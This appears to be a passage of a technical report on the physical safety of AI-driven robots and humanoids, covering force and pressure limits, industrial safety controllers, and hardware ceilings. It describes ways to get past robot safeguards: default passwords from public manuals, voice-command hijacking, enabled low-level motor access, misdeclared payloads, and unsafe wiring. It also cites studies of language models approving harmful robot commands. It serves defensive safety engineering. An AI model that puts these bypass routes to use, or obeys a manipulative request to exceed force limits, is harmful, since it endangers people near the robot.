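| Knife edge | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Point of an awl | 0.1 | 200 | 0.2 |

With the gripper pad, the robot would reach the 140 N force limit before the pressure limit. For contact areas below about 70 mm², a square roughly 8 mm wide, the pressure limit is stricter. It would allow the knife to press with only 2 N, which is about the weight of an apple and too little force to cut one.

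Pressure alone still doesn't fully describe how a knife can injure someone. A blade that slides along the skin can cut with less force than one that presses straight down, and the Mainz pain thresholds don't account for sliding because they come from pressing alone.

A weaker robot would not solve the problem. Even a Class I arm, which can exert at most 50 N, could press this blade hard enough to produce 50 MPa. No spoken or written instruction could make the arm exceed that limit, but it could still cut someone badly without exceeding it.

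### How a risk assessment deals with a sharp tool

A robot usually can't enforce a pressure limit while it works. Its sensors can estimate the total force at the hand, but pressure also depends on the contact area, which varies with the object's shape and how the skin deforms. Engineers therefore have to control pressure largely in advance, when they choose and design the tool.

When assessors evaluate the application, they work out which parts of the robot, the tool and the workpiece could touch which parts of a person, and whether the person could become trapped. Then they compare the force and pressure of each contact with the limits. A corner of a metal bracket can fail this check even when the arm carrying it passes.

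If a blunt gripper presses too hard, engineers can reduce its force or speed until it meets the limits. That doesn't work for an exposed blade, because a force low enough to be safe is also too low for the job. Instead, they have to keep people from touching a sharp edge, either by rounding it off if the task doesn't need it sharp or by covering it. A screwdriving tool, for example, can keep the screw inside a sleeve that slides back only when the tool presses against the workpiece.

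When the blade has to stay exposed, the engineers can stop relying on PFL for that part of the job. For example, an arm that trims plastic parts could work under PFL while it carries them, then stop whenever someone comes near the exposed blade.

All these measures depend on knowing the tool. In a factory, it is usually bolted to the arm, and the robot uses it in much the same way thousands of times a day. If the company switches to a different blade, it can reassess the application before restarting the line.

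### When a robot can pick up anything

A humanoid with working hands can change its tool in seconds, and a person may ask for a change without realizing it. If someone says "Bring me something to open this box," the robot could pick up a key, a pair of scissors or a kitchen knife.

The number of combinations of object, grip and task quickly becomes unmanageable. If a robot can hold each of 50 household objects in three ways and use it for four tasks, there are 600 combinations. Checking each against the twelve body regions in ISO/TS 15066 would take 7,200 assessments, even without considering whether the person might be trapped. Many of the assessments would be trivial, but somebody would still have to identify the dangerous combinations.

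Harmless objects can also become dangerous, as when a drinking glass breaks or someone heats a saucepan. Barez argues that no factory bench test can predict what an AI model will do with a new object in a messy human environment. He is right that testing can't cover every case, but tests can rule out particular dangers, such as a hand that closes too hard.

A manufacturer could make the problem manageable by letting the robot handle only objects on an approved list. It could assess those objects in advance, much as engineers assess a factory tool. But the robot would have to recognize each object and its condition correctly, and GPT-6 Sol's failure to recognize a baby doll in the RoboHarm tests suggests that this is not easy. A household robot that refused every unfamiliar object would also be far less useful.

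Another option is to treat everything in the robot's hand as sharp until a reliable check shows otherwise. The robot could then carry unknown objects across a room but would have to stop before it got close to anyone. This avoids relying on the AI model's description of the object, but the robot couldn't hand someone a cup without another way to establish that it was intact and not too hot.

Barez recommends a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A zone could prevent a stabbing if the knife counted as part of the arm. A hand holding a knife with a 20 cm blade would then have to stop at least 20 cm further away than an empty hand. But a pellet would cross the zone without the arm entering it, and a care robot's arms have to enter the zone to help someone out of bed.

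The design of the hand can rule out some hazards. Fingers too thick to fit inside a trigger guard can't pull the trigger in the ordinary way, whatever anyone tells the AI model. The same hand would probably struggle with scissors, so this protection works best for a robot with a narrow job, such as moving laundry, that doesn't need most household tools.

### Which hazards need judgement and which need a force ceiling

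A force limit is the right protection when the robot's own push or blow causes the injury. An arm that swings into a face or a hand that crushes a finger does the same damage whether the cause was a malicious request, a software fault or a camera that missed the person. Good judgement by the AI model can't replace the limit, because the model may have planned a harmless movement with no information that anyone was in the way.

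Other actions are harmless or dangerous depending on the situation. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the water can be identical whether it lands in a mug or on a child's hand. In both cases the robot needs only enough force to hold and tip the kettle, so no force limit could prevent the scald and still let the robot fill the mug.

Sometimes an earlier step makes an action dangerous. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes an example from the Binghamton researchers' work on plan checkers, programs that review a robot's plan before it acts. Throwing away a cardboard box is normally harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medication in it. Similarly, taking a walking stick from a person who needs it may require only a few newtons, but the person can then fall and break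 a hip.

Current models are not reliable enough to make such judgements alone. The Robot Report describes a study in which every language model approved at least one robot command that could cause serious harm. The researchers called for independent safety certification like that used in aviation and medicine. Barez also wants safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, but his kettle example shows that this is hard, because something still has to determine whether a mug or a hand is under the spout.

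Engineers can leave less to the robot's judgment by using sensors and locks to enforce some of the conditions for safe use. A kettle with a temperature sensor could keep its spout locked when the water is hot unless a separate sensor detected a mug in a fixed stand. A knife drawer could have a lock that only a person can open. These measures don't require the AI model to recognize a bad intention, and telling the model a false story wouldn't unlock the spout or the drawer.

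They work for hazards that designers can anticipate and describe in physical terms. Few homes have a sensor that could tell a box of rubbish from a box with medication in it, so the robot still depends on the AI model, or a person, to keep track of what is in each box.

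## Force limits held in a separate safety controller: industrial collaborative robots

Many industrial arms that work beside people have a separate safety controller that enforces safety-rated limits, so the AI model's judgement doesn't have to be the last protection against harm from the robot's own force. Doosan Robotics of South Korea, Techman Robot of Taiwan and Universal Robots of Denmark publish documentation explaining how their safety functions work. It is written for factory engineers, but it is detailed enough to work out which parts of the system an instruction could affect.

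### What the safety controller measures

A sensor in each joint measures its angle, and the controller calculates the joint's speed from how fast the angle changes. The torque reading comes from the motor current or a torque sensor. Much of that torque only holds up the arm, so the controller has to separate out the torque from contact. According to Omron's *TM Collaborative Robot S Series Safety Manual*, which covers arms made by Techman, the controller subtracts the torque that a mathematical model predicts for the weight of the arm, the tool and the workpiece, and treats the rest as external.

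If a joint delivers 50 N·m and the model predicts that the arm and its load need 20 N·m, the other 30 N·m must be countering an outside force, such as 60 N on the hand half a metre from the joint.

The table lists the main quantities the controller calculates this way. The last column gives the tolerances from Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*.

| Quantity | How the controller obtains it | What limiting it helps with | Tolerance |
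|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Measured torque minus the torque that the arm and its load need | Contact along the arm, not just at the hand | None listed (factory setting) |
| Tool force | Joint torques, converted using the arm's geometry | Clamping by the hand | 25 N |
| Tool speed | Joint speeds, converted using the arm's geometry | The first force peak of an impact | 50 mm/s |
| Momentum | Moving mass times speed | Impacts, especially with a heavy load | 3 kg·m/s |
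| Power | Torque times speed at each joint, added together | Hard pushes while the arm is moving | 10 W |

An arm needs several of these limits because each misses some hazards. A 60 W power limit allows a push of 240 N at 0.25 m/s but 1,200 N at 0.05 m/s, and it doesn't restrict an arm that squeezes without moving, because that arm uses no mechanical power. A force limit covers the slow squeeze, but it needs time to stop the arm after contact. The German accident insurers' association (DGUV) therefore advises in *Collaborative robot systems* that force monitoring normally needs safe speed monitoring as well.

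Universal Robots recommends the momentum limit for brief impacts, but that limit has a large tolerance of 3 kg·m/s. The 5 kg example robot from the first section has a momentum of 4.2 kg·m/s at 0.84 m/s, its maximum speed for contact with the chest. The tolerance on tool speed is only about 6% of 0.84 m/s, so the speed limit is the better way to enforce a calculated contact speed.

### Two channels that have to agree

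A single faulty sensor could make a fast arm appear slow, so ISO 10218-1 required that no single fault disable a safety function (Texas Instruments, 2022). Engineers call this design Category 3 and usually achieve it with two channels, each with its own signal path and its own way of stopping the motors.

Suppose the speed limit is 0.25 m/s, and one channel calculates a speed of 0.2 m/s while the other calculates 0.4 m/s. The controller can't determine which is right, so it stops the arm. Doosan Robotics' *Safety Rated I/O* describes the same rule for signals from emergency-stop buttons and other protective devices. Each signal arrives twice, and if the two copies differ, the robot stops and displays an error.

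According to Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Functions*, the power cutoff also has two switches, either of which can cut power to both the motors and the brakes. Springs typically close a robot's brakes, and current holds them open, so losing power applies them. If one switch sticks, the other can still stop the arm.

Comparing two channels can detect a fault in one of them, but not an error that they share. If someone enters the wrong weight for the workpiece, both channels subtract the same wrong number and calculate the same wrong force. The comparison also can't detect that someone has set a threshold too high.

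### From an excess reading to a protective stop

When a reading crosses its threshold, the safety controller triggers a protective stop. Doosan Robotics' *Robot limits and safety* describes four ways of stopping:

- Cut motor power immediately.
- Brake as hard as possible, then cut motor power.
- Brake as hard as possible, then hold position with the power on.
- Give way in the direction opposite to the collision, then hold position.

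Engineers can choose among several of these responses for most limits, but exceeding the joint torque limit always cuts the power immediately. They can set the arm to give way only for collisions and excess tool force, where doing so could free someone the arm has trapped.

After a force or torque stop, Techman's arms also soften and move in the direction of the applied force within a 750-millisecond period. Omron warns that this movement can pinch someone. A Universal Robots arm backs off too, but its standard controller handles that movement. Universal Robots does not count it as part of the safety function, so the safety rating covers the stop but not the release of a trapped hand.

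An emergency stop cuts the power, so a Techman arm sags slightly before the brakes hold it, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load. These problems are manageable for an arm bolted to a bench, but a robot that needs power to stay balanced may fall over.

### What performance level d means

A performance level (PL) grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, from a (the least reliable) to e (the most). Doosan, Techman and Universal Robots rate their safety functions at PL d, which allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one in every 1 to 10 million hours. A dangerous failure means the function wouldn't work when needed, but someone is injured only if the arm also does something harmful before anyone notices the fault.

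Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Monitoring Function* lists 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the joint-torque and tool-force limits, and 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ for speed, momentum and power. The first rate is one failure in about 290 years of non-stop operation. At that rate, three or four arms a year would lose that function in a fleet of 1,000 running day and night. Universal Robots states a rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each of its functions, less than half of Doosan's.

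When a safety function depends on another device, their dangerous failure rates add up. For example, a laser scanner might detect a person nearby and signal the arm to switch to a lower force limit. Doosan's safety inputs fail dangerously 4.04 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which raises the total for the force limit to 4.34 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, not counting the scanner.

The failure rate doesn't account for whether the chosen threshold is safe or for the chance that someone talks an operator into raising it.

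### Why the contact force can exceed the set value

Doosan Robotics' *Robot Limits* cautions that the external force may differ from the configured limit once the arm has stopped. The controller triggers the stop when the force reading reaches the limit, and the arm keeps moving for a short time afterwards.

When an arm presses down on a hand lying on a table, the force rises quickly. ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so at 0.1 m/s the force rises by 7.5 N every millisecond. If the arm continues at that speed for 10 milliseconds after the reading crosses 140 N, the PFL limit for a clamped hand, the force reaches 215 N. The engineers would have to set the threshold at 65 N to keep the force within the limit. At 0.25 m/s, no threshold would be low enough, because the force would rise by 188 N in those 10 milliseconds. The 10-millisecond delay is illustrative, and a real arm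 would also need time to brake.

Omron warns that the applied force will exceed the set tool-force limit, and by more at higher speeds, so the limit can't be the main protection against a collision.

The arm's position can also make a force hard to detect. The controller can only infer a force at the hand if that force turns the joints. When the arm is almost straight, a push along its length passes close to the joints and barely turns them. An external torque of 30 N·m corresponds to a force of 60 N acting 50 cm from the joint's axis, but 600 N at 5 cm. The motors gain the same leverage, so the arm can press very hard while moving slowly. This effect is greatest at positions called singularities.

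Techman's force and torque limits have two exception zones, one where the arm is fully extended and one where the hand is close to the base. Omron warns that the force estimate may be wrong near a singularity and recommends monitoring joint torque there as well, rather than relying on the tool-force limit alone. But a force that barely turns a joint also adds little to the torque reading, so it is more dependable to keep the arm out of these zones with position limits, which Omron also recommends.

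Some gaps depend on the settings. On a Universal Robots arm, the three wrist joints may exceed the force limit if someone has disabled a separate function that limits clamping by the wrist. Techman's default settings for working near people comply with ISO/TS 15066 only when the arm carries no load.

### Passwords, locked settings and checksums

Anyone at the control screen of a Universal Robots arm can view its safety limits, but changing them requires a password, according to the company's *Safety Configuration*. Doosan also locks its limits with a safety password, and Techman lets an administrator decide which users may change which settings. Universal Robots and Omron publish default passwords in their documentation, so the password offers little protection until the buyer changes it.

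Universal Robots sets the maximum joint torque at the factory and gives users no way to change it. On a Techman arm, logging in to the safety settings stops the robot, so a person can't use those settings to raise a limit while the arm is pushing.

Techman's arms also display a checksum, a short code such as 36B9 that the software calculates from the safety settings. The code changes when someone saves a different limit. An engineer can record it after the risk assessment, and the operator can compare it with the display before each shift. The checksum doesn't prevent changes, and it reveals them only if someone compares the codes.

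### What an instruction to push harder can change

Suppose a company connects a VLM to an arm with a tool-force limit of 140 N. A worker asks the robot to press a plastic cover into place, and the model sends a command for 60 N. The cover doesn't click shut, so the worker tells the robot to push harder, and the model sends a command for 200 N.

The motion controller increases the motor currents, and the measured force rises past 60 N and then 100 N. When it crosses 140 N, the safety controller stops the arm. A Universal Robots arm also continuously calculates how much torque each joint may produce without exceeding the force limit, and the joints stay within that range. Either way, the instruction changes the requested force but not the threshold.

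More persuasive instructions wouldn't raise the force limit, because the safety controller never receives them. A false story about someone trapped under the cover might lead the model to request 2,000 N, but the arm would still stop at the same force reading.

After such a stop, a Techman arm stays in a recovery mode until someone holds down the reset button for more than a second or sends the equivalent signal through a reset input. If the company wired that input to the computer running the AI model, the model could repeatedly restart the arm and push up to the limit each time. A person should therefore control the reset.

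Nobody appears to have published force measurements from such an arm taken while a person tried to override its limit with instructions. The conclusion that the limit would hold rests on the documented design and on the assumption that the company installed the arm correctly.

An instruction can still change how much harm the arm does within its limits. A request to hurry makes the arm approach faster, which increases the overshoot after contact. A request to reach further can bring the arm close to a singularity.

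An instruction can change which limit applies, because these arms store more than one set. Doosan lets engineers define zones with their own limits. Techman's arms have one set of speed and force limits for working near people and another for full performance. A Universal Robots arm switches to reduced limits near a virtual boundary, or within 500 milliseconds of an external signal. If a worker sends the robot to a bench where the engineers have allowed 300 N, the robot may push with 300 N there, although nobody has changed a setting. That is acceptable only if the engineers assessed that bench and a safety-rated sensor, rather than the AI model, confirms that nobody is near it.

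Techman allows engineers to make the force and torque limits active only while a safety input activates them. An arm set up this way has no such limits the rest of the time, so whatever controls that input matters as much as the threshold.

### How words could reach the safety settings

The most obvious way for the AI model to reach the safety settings is through a shared computer. If the model can operate the screen where engineers enter the limits, only a password protects those limits, and the model may have seen the default password in a public manual. Even if the model can't use that screen, an attacker who takes control of its computer may be able to reach the settings from there.

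Security researchers showed at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, that they could take over a Unitree humanoid through its voice interface, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* and the researchers' conference talk (Qu, in *Skynet Starter Kit*). This is more serious than a model agreeing to a harmful request, because the attackers gained control of the robot's computer. But they did not test a safety-rated force limit, so the result doesn't show that a separate safety controller would have failed.

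Attackers may not need to change a limit if they can command the motors directly. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), a robotics engineer explains that Unitree often shipped its four-legged robots with remote login and low-level control enabled to make debugging easier. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before sale. A safety controller that monitors the actual speed and torque should still stop the robot, since its readings don't depend on who sent the command. An uncertified check between the AI model and the motor commands would not, because the attacker's commands would bypass it.

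Some values that affect the force limit may lie outside the locked settings. On Techman's arms, the weight of the workpiece is part of the robot's program, which an AI model might write or edit. If the program is set for an empty gripper but the arm is holding a 5 kg box, the box's 49 N weight shows up in the controller's force estimate, but doesn't trip a 140 N limit by itself. If the arm then lowers the box onto somebody's hand, the hand's upward push and the box's weight partly cancel in that estimate. The hand would have to push up with 189 N before the estimate reached 140 N.

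This can happen without anyone intending harm, for example if a worker asks for the heavier of two boxes. To prevent it, the robot could weigh each object after lifting it and stop if the measured weight doesn't match the declared weight.

The wiring can also let an instruction override the limits. Universal Robots' *e Series User manual* warns installers to keep safety signals separate from ordinary ones, because mixing them could override the safety functions. If an ordinary output from the AI model's computer were wired to the input that selects reduced limits, an instruction could lead the model to turn those limits off.

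Remote access or a software update could change the robot's limits without anyone standing at the robot, if it can rewrite the safety controller's program or stored limits. Omron recommends firewalls, multifactor authentication and physical barriers to the control equipment, and disclaims liability if intruders on the customer's network alter the safety settings. Requiring someone to turn a key on the robot before it accepts any change to its limits would be a stronger protection, because no message to the AI model could turn the key.

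A message could still persuade a person who has access to the limits. Suppose an arm stops several times an hour, and the AI model suggests raising the force threshold to keep production moving. The suggestion sounds reasonable and may sometimes be right. Omron acknowledges that a heavy load at full reach can trip the default joint-torque limits. It leaves the adjustment to the user, who must ensure that the new values still comply with ISO/TS 15066 and repeat the risk assessment. An operator under pressure to restart the line might change the limits without repeating the assessment.

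Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that settings other than those the risk assessment calls for can expose people to hazards. An older manual, Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, makes the company that installs the robot responsible for ensuring users don't modify the safety measures. It also advises training employees to recognize phishing emails.

When an arm keeps stopping, Omron tells users to check the load, the tool weight and the condition of the joints. A factory could bar operators from approving their own requests for a higher limit. The person approving the request would need to see the risk assessment, not just the AI model's explanation for raising the limit.

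## How hard a humanoid can hit, and what hardware can limit

If a robot's safety controller fails, or the robot never had one, the only limits left are physical, such as how strong the motors are, how fast they can turn and how much the limbs weigh. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian humanoid maker, gives an idea of how much harm a humanoid might do then.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

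Gruendel's complaint describes impact tests on the Figure 02, a humanoid that had worked on an assembly line at a BMW plant. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* quotes its claim that the impacts were "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel also estimated that the robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

In another incident, a malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Reports differ on how deep a gash it left in the stainless-steel door. Landymore quotes a quarter of an inch (6 mm) from the complaint, and Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, gives the same figure. Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives three-quarters of an inch but credits Futurism, which published Landymore's article, so the larger figure is probably a copying error.

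The complaint also accuses Figure of weakening its safeguards. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists a dropped certification for the emergency stop and employees who stood near the robots without the required barriers. It also describes a robot that came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Landymore reports the claim that Figure removed a safety feature because its chief engineer "did not like the aesthetic appearance". Neither article identifies the feature, so whether it would have limited the robot's force is unclear.

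Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company fired Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to Kalil, Gruendel had received a positive review five weeks before his dismissal, and Figure told him the reason was a change in business direction. The conflicting explanations for his firing aren't evidence of how hard the robot hits. Figure had not yet filed a response when Kalil wrote, and no ruling, settlement or trial date appears to be public, so the test results remain one side's claims.

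The press reports don't give the forces in newtons or identify the pain threshold that Gruendel used. If that threshold was the 130 N that ISO/TS 15066 permits for the skull, 20 times that would be 2,600 N. In the impact model from the first section, a limb with an effective mass of 5 kg would produce that force on a skull at 4.4 m/s, which is slower than a boxer's punch. This is only a rough check, because the model describes blows near the pain threshold, not ones that break bones, but it suggests that a robot doesn't have to be extraordinary to hit this hard.

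None of these reports suggests that a spoken or written instruction caused the punch or the near miss. But a robot that can punch through sheet steel during a malfunction has the same strength when its AI model follows a harmful request. Figure uses its own vision-language-action model, Helix, so a software guardrail may have no requested force to reject.

### Why a torque limit doesn't limit a blow

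Giving a robot weaker motors to make it safer limits how hard it can press, but has much less effect on how hard it can hit.

The Unitree G1, which appears to have fired the pellet gun, shows how much torque a fairly small humanoid needs. Weston Robot, a distributor, lists a maximum knee torque of 90 N·m for the standard model and 120 N·m for the EDU version. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) gives 120 N·m as the maximum for the G1's joints.

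Suppose a joint with 90 N·m of torque moves a limb that is 0.6 m long and has an effective mass of 5 kg at its end. If the end of the limb is already touching someone, the joint can press with

90 N·m / 0.6 m = 150 N

That is slightly above the 140 N limit for a clamped hand and well below the 220 N limit for a thigh.

The result is very different if the limb can swing before it hits. The energy a joint supplies is its torque times the angle it turns through, in radians. One radian is about 57 degrees, roughly the swing of a short kick:

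90 N·m × 1 rad = 90 J

½ × 5 kg × v² = 90 J, so v = 6 m/s

The limb reaches this speed in 0.2 seconds, before most people could react and press an emergency stop. In the impact model, hitting a person's chest at that speed produces a peak force of about 2,000 N, more than 13 times what the same joint can exert by pressing.

The table shows how the force depends on the distance the limb travels before contact. The calculation ignores friction, gravity and the motor's top speed, and it assumes the motor stops pushing at contact.

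| Free travel before contact (cm) | Energy (J) | Speed (m/s) | Peak force on a chest (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.84 | 280 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.9 | 630 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 3.0 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 45 | 4.2 | 1,410 |
| 60 | 90 | 6.0 | 2,000 |

The limb needs 1.2 cm of free travel to reach the 280 N limit for a brief blow to the chest. To keep a 60 cm swing within that limit by restricting torque alone, engineers would have to reduce the joint's torque to 1.8 N·m. The limb could then press with only 3 N, too little to lift a full cup of coffee. A useful robot therefore needs a limit on speed as well as torque.

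### Motors, power supplies and gears

A circuit that can't pass more than a certain current limits a motor's torque, and therefore how hard the joint can press. With the example motor and 100:1 gearbox from the first section, a supply that can deliver at most 7 amperes would limit the joint to 70 N·m, or a push of 140 N at half a metre from the joint.

Motor drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors, usually have a current limit in their own software too, but an intruder who can rewrite that software can raise the limit. A fuse is a physical limit, but it has to heat up before it melts and may carry more than its rated current for several seconds, which is long enough for the robot to strike many times. A single fuse on the battery also does little to protect people from the arms, because it has to let through all the current the legs need, so each arm joint would need its own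 limit.

The supply voltage limits speed. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, and it stops accelerating when the two are nearly equal. The example motor generates 0.1 volts for each radian per second, so on a 48-volt supply it can't spin much faster than 480 radians per second, which the gearbox reduces to 4.8 at the joint. The end of a 0.6 m limb would move at no more than 2.9 m/s, less than half the speed in the kick example.

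Engineers would have to reduce the supply to 14 volts to keep the limb below 0.84 m/s. They would also have to account for field weakening, a way of driving a motor beyond its normal top speed with less torque. Each joint would have to be even slower because the speeds of the shoulder, elbow and waist can add up at the hand.

Engineers can also limit speed through gearing. A 400:1 gearbox would reduce the limb's top speed from 2.9 to 0.72 m/s on the same 48-volt supply. But the joint could then press four times as hard with the same current, which would make clamping more dangerous.

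A higher gear ratio also makes the limb hit as if it were heavier. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, has to stop when the limb stops, and its contribution to the effective mass grows with the square of the gear ratio. A small rotor that adds 1.4 kg at the hand through a 100:1 gearbox adds 22 kg through a 400:1 gearbox. The change in gearbox cuts the top speed by 75%, but the peak force on a chest at that speed would fall by only 57%, from about 1,070 N to 460 N.

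Weston Robot lists the G1 as having low-inertia motors, which reduce this problem. It cites faster response and better cooling as their advantages and does not mention safer collisions.

### Clutches, springs and lighter arms

In a slip clutch, a spring presses two surfaces together so that they turn as one until the torque exceeds a set level, when they slip. A clutch that slips at 84 N·m limits the force at the end of a 0.6 m arm to 140 N, however much current the motor receives. Halfway along the arm, the same torque produces 280 N, so the clutch gives less protection to a person trapped near the robot's elbow than to one trapped at its hand. When the arm presses downwards, its own weight adds to the force.

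In a collision, a slipping clutch lets the motor keep turning while the limb stops. This removes most of the rotor's contribution to the impact, but the limb's mass still contributes. Clutches also wear, which changes the torque at which they slip, and an arm may drop what it is holding when its clutch slips.

An elastic drive has a spring between the gearbox and the limb. The spring softens the first moments of a collision because the limb can stop before the rotor does. The robot can also estimate the force by measuring how far the spring has stretched. But the spring passes on the motor's full torque once it has stretched far enough, so it does not limit the force. It can also store energy. If a joint spring twists by 0.3 radians at 90 N·m, it holds 13.5 J, enough to throw a 5 kg limb at 2.3 m/s even after the motor has lost power.

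Tendon drives pull on the joints with cables, much as forearm muscles move the fingers. The heavy motors can then sit in the torso or near the shoulder instead of in the moving arm. The company 1X uses tendon drives in NEO, its home humanoid.

At the same speed, halving an arm's effective mass from 5 kg to 2.5 kg reduces the peak force on a chest by 27%. But if the motor stays the same, the lighter arm accelerates faster. After a one-radian swing at 90 N·m, it would reach 8.5 m/s instead of 6 m/s and hit the chest with about 2,060 N, slightly more than the heavier arm. A lighter arm reduces the impact force when engineers also limit its speed or use the weight saving to fit smaller motors.

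Padding reduces the force by spreading the collision over a longer distance, and it helps most where the body is hard. A pad as stiff as a chest would reduce the peak force by 29% on a chest and 62% on a skull. This works only until the pad is fully compressed, so a thin layer gives little protection against a fast blow.

### Circuits that remove power

A power-removal circuit stops the motors from producing torque by disconnecting their power or blocking the signals that switch their current on and off. Unlike a small motor or a slip clutch, it has no effect until something triggers it.

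An emergency-stop button wired directly to such a circuit works whatever the AI model is doing. A circuit that only the AI model's computer can trigger offers much weaker protection, because an instruction that leads the model to push too hard may also lead it not to stop. Safety controllers on industrial arms avoid this problem by triggering the circuit based on their own measurements.

The circuit also takes time to act. If a switch needs 20 milliseconds to open, a limb moving at 6 m/s travels 12 cm in that time. The limb then keeps moving until a brake, friction or a person's body stops it. An arm that falls freely through 60 cm reaches 3.4 m/s without motor power. Cutting power is therefore better at freeing a clamped person than at preventing a blow, and even then the person may stay clamped if the arm's weight is resting on them.

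### Why a humanoid can't simply be weaker

A humanoid's legs have to be strong enough to hold it up, and that strength also lets them kick, as in the earlier example. The 4NE1, a two-legged humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 80 kg. If a robot of that weight squats on both legs with its weight acting 25 cm behind the knees, each knee needs about 98 N·m of torque to hold the position. Holding the same position on one leg would take twice as much.

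Legs have to be fast as well. In a normal human walk, each foot is on the ground for roughly 60% of the time, so it has to cover the full stride in the other 40%, at an average of 2.5 times the walking speed. The G1's brochure gives a top speed of 2 m/s, so with a similar gait its feet would have to average 5 m/s in the air. A hardware limit that made kicks harmless would stop the robot from walking at its top speed.

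The robot can also hurt someone by walking into them. A rigid 35 kg robot moving at 2 m/s would hit a chest with a peak force of about 1,370 N, nearly five times the limit for a brief blow. A real robot's joints would give somewhat, but making its arms weaker would do little to reduce the force of the collision.

A humanoid's arms can be weaker than its legs, but they must still be strong enough to lift things. If a humanoid holds a 20 kg box with both hands, half a metre in front of its shoulders, each shoulder needs 49 N·m for the box and perhaps another 15 N·m to hold up the arm itself. If the robot then puts the box down and uses the same 64 N·m to press down on someone's hand with one arm, the arm's weight adds to the push. The force is about 157 N, above the 140 N limit for a clamped hand.

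Lifting rarely requires speed, though. An arm with a low supply voltage could be strong enough to lift the box but too slow to strike a dangerous blow. It could still crush someone, so a safety-rated force limit would have to cover clamping.

The third difficulty is that a fixed limit can't adapt to the situation. The 5 kg example robot can touch a face at no more than 0.16 m/s if the force has to stay below 65 N. If engineers built that speed limit into the hardware, the hand would take almost four seconds to move 60 cm, even in an empty room. If they chose 0.84 m/s, which is slow enough to protect the chest, a blow to the face could reach five times the permitted force.

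These objections are good reasons not to rely on hardware limits alone, but they don't justify omitting them. Engineers can set the hardware ceiling just above what the robot's hardest task requires and use a safety controller to enforce lower limits near people. If the controller fails, the robot can still hurt someone, but the hardware will keep its strength and speed close to what its hardest task requires.

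### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A dynamically stable robot must keep powering its joints to stay upright, so unlike an arm bolted to a bench, it may fall over when it loses power.

People in the industry worry about humanoids falling as the machines get heavier. Some models approach 200 pounds (91 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in mid-2026. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you."

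A fall releases much more energy than a kick. An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 710 J when it falls, nearly eight times the energy of the one-radian swing. Locking the joints with brakes doesn't help if the robot is off balance, because it topples like a pole. The top of a rigid pole 1.7 m tall hits the floor at 7.1 m/s.

The danger continues after the fall, because much of an 80 kg robot's 785 N weight could rest on someone underneath it. The highest clamping limit in the PFL table is 220 N. A robot without power can't get up, so another person would have to lift it off.

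Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Journal that if 4NE1 detects a problem, such as a knee that stops responding, it first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it folds down onto itself in a controlled collapse. This should make it less likely to hit someone standing a metre away, but it would help less if a child were at the robot's feet or the robot were lifting a patient. This is the company's own claim, and the Journal's report includes no test results. Reger's example was a failed knee, so it doesn't show how well the robot would control its collapse if all its joints lost power at once.

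Some companies avoid the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin claims that the robot "will not fall." If that holds while the robot is reaching and carrying loads, the robot can stop and cut the power when it detects excessive force, much as an industrial arm does. However, a wheeled base can't climb ordinary stairs.

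A two-legged robot could have separate power circuits for its arms and legs. If a hand pressed too hard, the safety controller could cut power to the arms while the legs kept the robot standing. Suddenly losing arm power could still upset the robot's balance, particularly if it dropped a heavy load or had been using its arms to steady itself. Separate circuits also don't solve the problem of stopping a kick, because the robot may need the kicking leg to stay upright.

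Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, writes that stopping an industrial robot partway through an action can create new risks. He recommends interrupting the robot at random points during tests and comparing its response with an approved stopping plan. For a humanoid, those points should include the middle of a step and the middle of a lift, when a stop that works while the robot is standing still could make it fall or drop the person it is holding.

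### What other manufacturers propose

Other companies at the Chicago trade fair that the Journal covered emphasized sensing and computing over weaker hardware. Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids that runs on its Blackwell chips. According to Amit Goel, a senior director at the company, the system uses sensor data to stop the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue otherwise. This could prevent many unnecessary stops, which matters for a robot that might fall when it stops.

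Goel also said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and in detail. The industrial safety controllers in the previous section, by contrast, don't receive the AI model's plan. Information about the task could help a safety system recognize danger earlier. But if the safety system receives messages from the AI model that a person has moved away or that a lift needs more force, a misleading instruction to the model might affect the safety system's decisions. It would be safer to let information from the AI model make the limits stricter but never looser. Goel's remarks don't establish which arrangement Nvidia uses.

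Fort Robotics, based in Philadelphia, sells controllers and software that combine information, such as a person's location and pose, from several sources. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, said that this information must be trustworthy enough for a robot to use in safety decisions. Cameras and sensors mounted in the workspace can also contribute. They could detect a person whom the robot's body hides from its own cameras, but only where they are installed.

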